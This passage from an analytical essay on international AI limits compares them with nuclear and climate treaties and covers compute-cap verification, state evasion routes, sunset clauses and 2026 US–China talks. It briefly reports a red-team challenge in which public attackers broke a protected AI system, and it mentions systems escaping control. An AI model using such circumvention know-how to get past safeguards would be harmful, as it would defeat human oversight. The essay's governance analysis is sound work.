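History also suggests that an unequal deal will fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other. A cap on AI that froze an American lead would give China the same reason to refuse.

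### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a more systematic way to compare AI with earlier technologies. They rate every major weapons technology of the modern era on two qualities. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty.

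Their data cover 24 technologies. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970: limits with few obstacles | 16 cases, including warships and tanks: limits checked from a distance or with restricted inspections |
| Military uses hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones: almost no limits |

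Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections. Anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems combine. American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet officials wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle. Only close inspection could have settled such disputes, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspection would expose its most sensitive space technology.

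They also place AI in the dead zone. Any sign that a system is for military use is likely to lie deep in its code, and AI will soon be part of so many weapons and products that states will refuse to show that code to a rival. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

That forecast goes further than Coe and Vaynman's evidence. Their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI is largely that kind of technology. Their history of missiles also shows that limits on a technology can become possible even if they weren't at first. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from similar pads, so the Americans demanded inspections of both. By 1971 the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. American intelligence could tell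 them apart, and negotiators dropped the demand. The obstacle had disappeared within a decade, though Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I more to better satellites.

A cap on compute would also avoid part of the problem. If it applied to every large training run, inspectors would need to know only how much computing went into a system, not whether it was for a hospital or an army. The naval treaties set a similar limit on tonnage. The second problem would remain, because the data centres would hold commercial and military secrets. A cap would be easier to verify than a ban on military AI, but because it would restrict civilian products as well as weapons, it would meet more of the economic resistance that emissions limits face.

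Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour when a capability is too hard to limit. Klyman and Piliero agree, and cite the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the number of ships. Others can see that a state has broken such a rule only after it has done so. That delay may be acceptable for a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign, but the rule would be of little use against a system that had already escaped control.

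### Could one country win for good?

One argument against both comparisons is that a lead in AI might be decisive and irreversible. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an unsigned blog post, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It argues that climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a stag hunt as the damage mounts, because each country comes to value a stable climate more than the benefit of leaving emissions cuts to others. In a race for AGI, the post argues, the winner's advantage grows, the loser may get no chance to retaliate, and neither side can see how far the other has got.

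The climate half of this comparison is too optimistic. Although damage has mounted since 1992, governments have still not accepted deep, binding caps on emissions. Cheap solar panels have probably changed their incentives more than fear of climate damage has.

Advanced AI could differ from nuclear weapons in how much a country gains by cheating. Repeated dealings can sustain restraint only if the gain from temporary cheating is limited, as the detection-lag model showed. If a few months of secret work could bring permanent dominance, even quick detection might not deter a country from trying. After the 1950s, neither superpower could gain such dominance from nuclear weapons, because each could retaliate after a first strike.

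The best reply to the post's argument, also given in the post, is that a country gains from racing alone only if it can control what it builds. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that two states each get 3 if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 10 if it keeps control of its system and −10 if it does not.

| Chance of losing control | Expected payoff from racing alone | Better choice if the other holds back |
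|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | Race |
| 35% | 3 | Either |
| 50% | 0 | Hold back |

The contest stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk exceeds 35 percent, but only if both governments believe the risk is that high and each knows the other believes it. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent will still race. Better evidence about how AI systems fail could therefore help a treaty more than better inspections would, at least at first.

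Nobody has shown that a lead would be decisive, and recent leads have been short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best models on public sale. Short leads make permanent dominance less likely, unless AI starts improving itself so fast that three months is enough. They also leave each side thinking it could win, and one study in Hatz's review finds that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

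Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), whose proposal Hatz describes, think states could deter a race without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Iran's experience suggests a drawback, since the threat of attack gave the country a reason to keep inspectors out.

### Checking a limit on compute

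Nobody has tried to verify an international limit on AI, but two detailed studies describe how states might do it. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors have to confirm both that the computing a state declares follows the rules and that the state is not doing any undeclared computing.

A state would begin by declaring its large data centres and their AI chips, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says this could start at once if governments allowed the visits. In time, chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within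 two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply from somewhere else.

Other countries would also look for undeclared sites. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, is hard to hide from satellites during construction. Smaller ones could pass for ordinary warehouses, and improved methods let several of them train one model together. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the few factories that make them, though this works better for future chips than for the millions already sold.

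Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to know what the chips are used for. Both studies propose tracking this with a form of bookkeeping called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can confirm that permitted work used 15 million, 6.6 million are left, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 10 million. But two such data centres working together would have 13.2 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough. Small gaps in the accounts can add up, as they can with plutonium at a large plant.

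Inspectors could confirm the permitted work by rerunning parts of it and comparing the results. Since neither side would hand its models to the other, the reruns would need a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power meters could roughly check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips, could compare the traffic with the declaration.

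A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in two bytes, a full update is about 2 terabytes, whereas a written answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but allow each group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users but would be of little use for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing technology. The method would fail if engineers learned to train with much smaller updates, and it does not restrict improvements made mainly by running a finished model.

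Finally, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying can reveal violations without new technology. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when satellites could not, although that took about fourteen years.

| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, visits and cameras | Yes, if states allow access | Exposes secrets |
| Satellite images | Yes | Misses small or disguised sites |
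| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Yes | Nobody knows how much they would catch |
| Security features inside chips | Partly; some are already common | A government may be able to defeat them |
| Network taps | No | Inspectors need devices that both sides trust |
| Power meters with partial re-runs | No | Needs a trusted data centre and better tests for faked work |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, all of which a state would have to defeat in order to cheat. They also say that states could probably get around the hardware-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they describe need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access could often do without them.

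Replacing missing technology with more access would require what governments have been least willing to give in arms control. They have repeatedly refused the access that would have proved compliance. The newer devices matter because they might remove the need for that access. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying.

Arms control has a small precedent for such a device. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. The inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, which differed between the two missiles. Fujimoto and Benz add that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will do harm. This is a large part of the case for limiting compute, since chips and electricity can be counted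 objectively.

In an earlier study of the same history, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker cautiously concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking compliance with limits on AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. The preparation included verification methods that protect secrets and a limited inspection system that governments could expand quickly if they wanted to. Nuclear inspectors gained stronger powers only in 1997, after the case of Iraq had shown what they could miss under the old ones.

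### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Even a perfectly verified compute cap would not stop AI from advancing. Finke points out that developers would keep improving their training data and algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns, so each permitted training run would produce a more capable system than the last. Scher and Thiergart list this among the core difficulties of verification.

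Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given result every year.

| Years after the cap starts | What a run at the cap can achieve, in compute at the starting level of efficiency | Cap needed to keep capability where it started |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the cap | 100% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32 times | about 3% |

A government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the cap and monitor smaller and smaller data centres. If the first cap equalled three months' work by 10,000 chips, the fifth-year cap would equal the same time on about 310. Inspectors who had started with a few giant sites would have to cover thousands of modest ones.

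Technical progress lowers the cost of cheating on AI limits, and neither nuclear arms control nor emissions limits has quite this problem. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its threshold. Technical progress helps emissions treaties, because cheaper solar power lowers the cost of complying.

After SALT I limited the number of missile launchers, the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. A compute cap would likewise push companies to compete on algorithms. The cap might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers test new ideas by training models, but nobody knows by how much. States could try to restrict the research itself, but this would probably be harder than limiting warheads, because a new algorithm can fit in a short document and needs no factory.

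The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits by a two-thirds vote. A similar rule would let an AI treaty lower its cap as algorithms improved. This would be only a partial remedy, because the Protocol's members used that power while substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were getting cheaper, whereas each cut in an AI cap would require members to give up more than the one before.

### Deciding when to lift the limit

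Most people who propose limiting AI expect the limit to end once developers know how to build more powerful systems safely. Finke looked for a model in earlier treaties, including START I, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. None of them specifies what would have to happen for its purpose to be fulfilled. They mostly set out how long they last and how an unhappy member can leave.

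Negotiators had no reason to specify when the world could safely have more anthrax or carbon dioxide, because nobody expected research to make either harmless. A limit on AI would need a clause stating when it could safely be relaxed, and neither record contains one.

Such a clause would be hard to write because the condition has to measure safety and resist manipulation by companies eager to resume. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limit too early.

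Lifting the limit after a year without AI accidents would be no better. The year might be free of accidents only because the systems were still weak, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident. A panel of experts could judge the evidence, but governments may not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. States would adopt a limit for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. If they could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty catching up. The notice period matches the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

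Both earlier records point to weaknesses in this plan. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and critics of the 2015 Iran deal used its expiry dates as a reason to abandon it early. A known end date would also let companies stockpile chips and start training the day the limit lapsed, as Finke acknowledges. The short notice period protects members against an outsider but also makes it easy for a member planning a breakout to leave. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

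The alternative is a limit that continues until members agree to lift it. That would protect better against a premature end, but governments that expect large benefits from AI would be less willing to sign.

### What governments and companies have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it for the first time in their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled the next round of talks for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"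 because Donald Trump dislikes the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some analysts thought the working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles.

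Trump and Xi disagreed openly about AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

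The promise would be very hard to verify. Satellites can detect missiles, but not whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. This is the dead zone that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Both governments may keep the promise anyway, since neither has an obvious wish to let software start a war, but then it requires little of them.

In the United States, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The commitments are voluntary and do not cap what the companies may build. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

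Finke recalls that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. When one company pauses alone, as when one country cuts emissions alone, most of the result depends on what the others do.

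The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The main advantage of a cap on capability over a cap on compute is that it would not loosen as algorithms improved. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expects companies under such a cap to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Competition would then move to whatever the limit left out, as it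 did under SALT I.

| Step | Who takes part | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Dialogue |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | United States and China | Pledge, reported only by American officials |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US government and AI companies | Pledge, with outside auditors |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | One company | Pledge |
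| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | None yet | Proposal for a pledge |

None of these is a binding limit on a state. The auditors may matter most for a future treaty, even though they will work only for American companies and will not give China any information directly. Baker and colleagues want companies to volunteer for trials of verification methods before governments need them, and it is much safer to discover that a method fails while auditing a willing company than while inspecting a rival.
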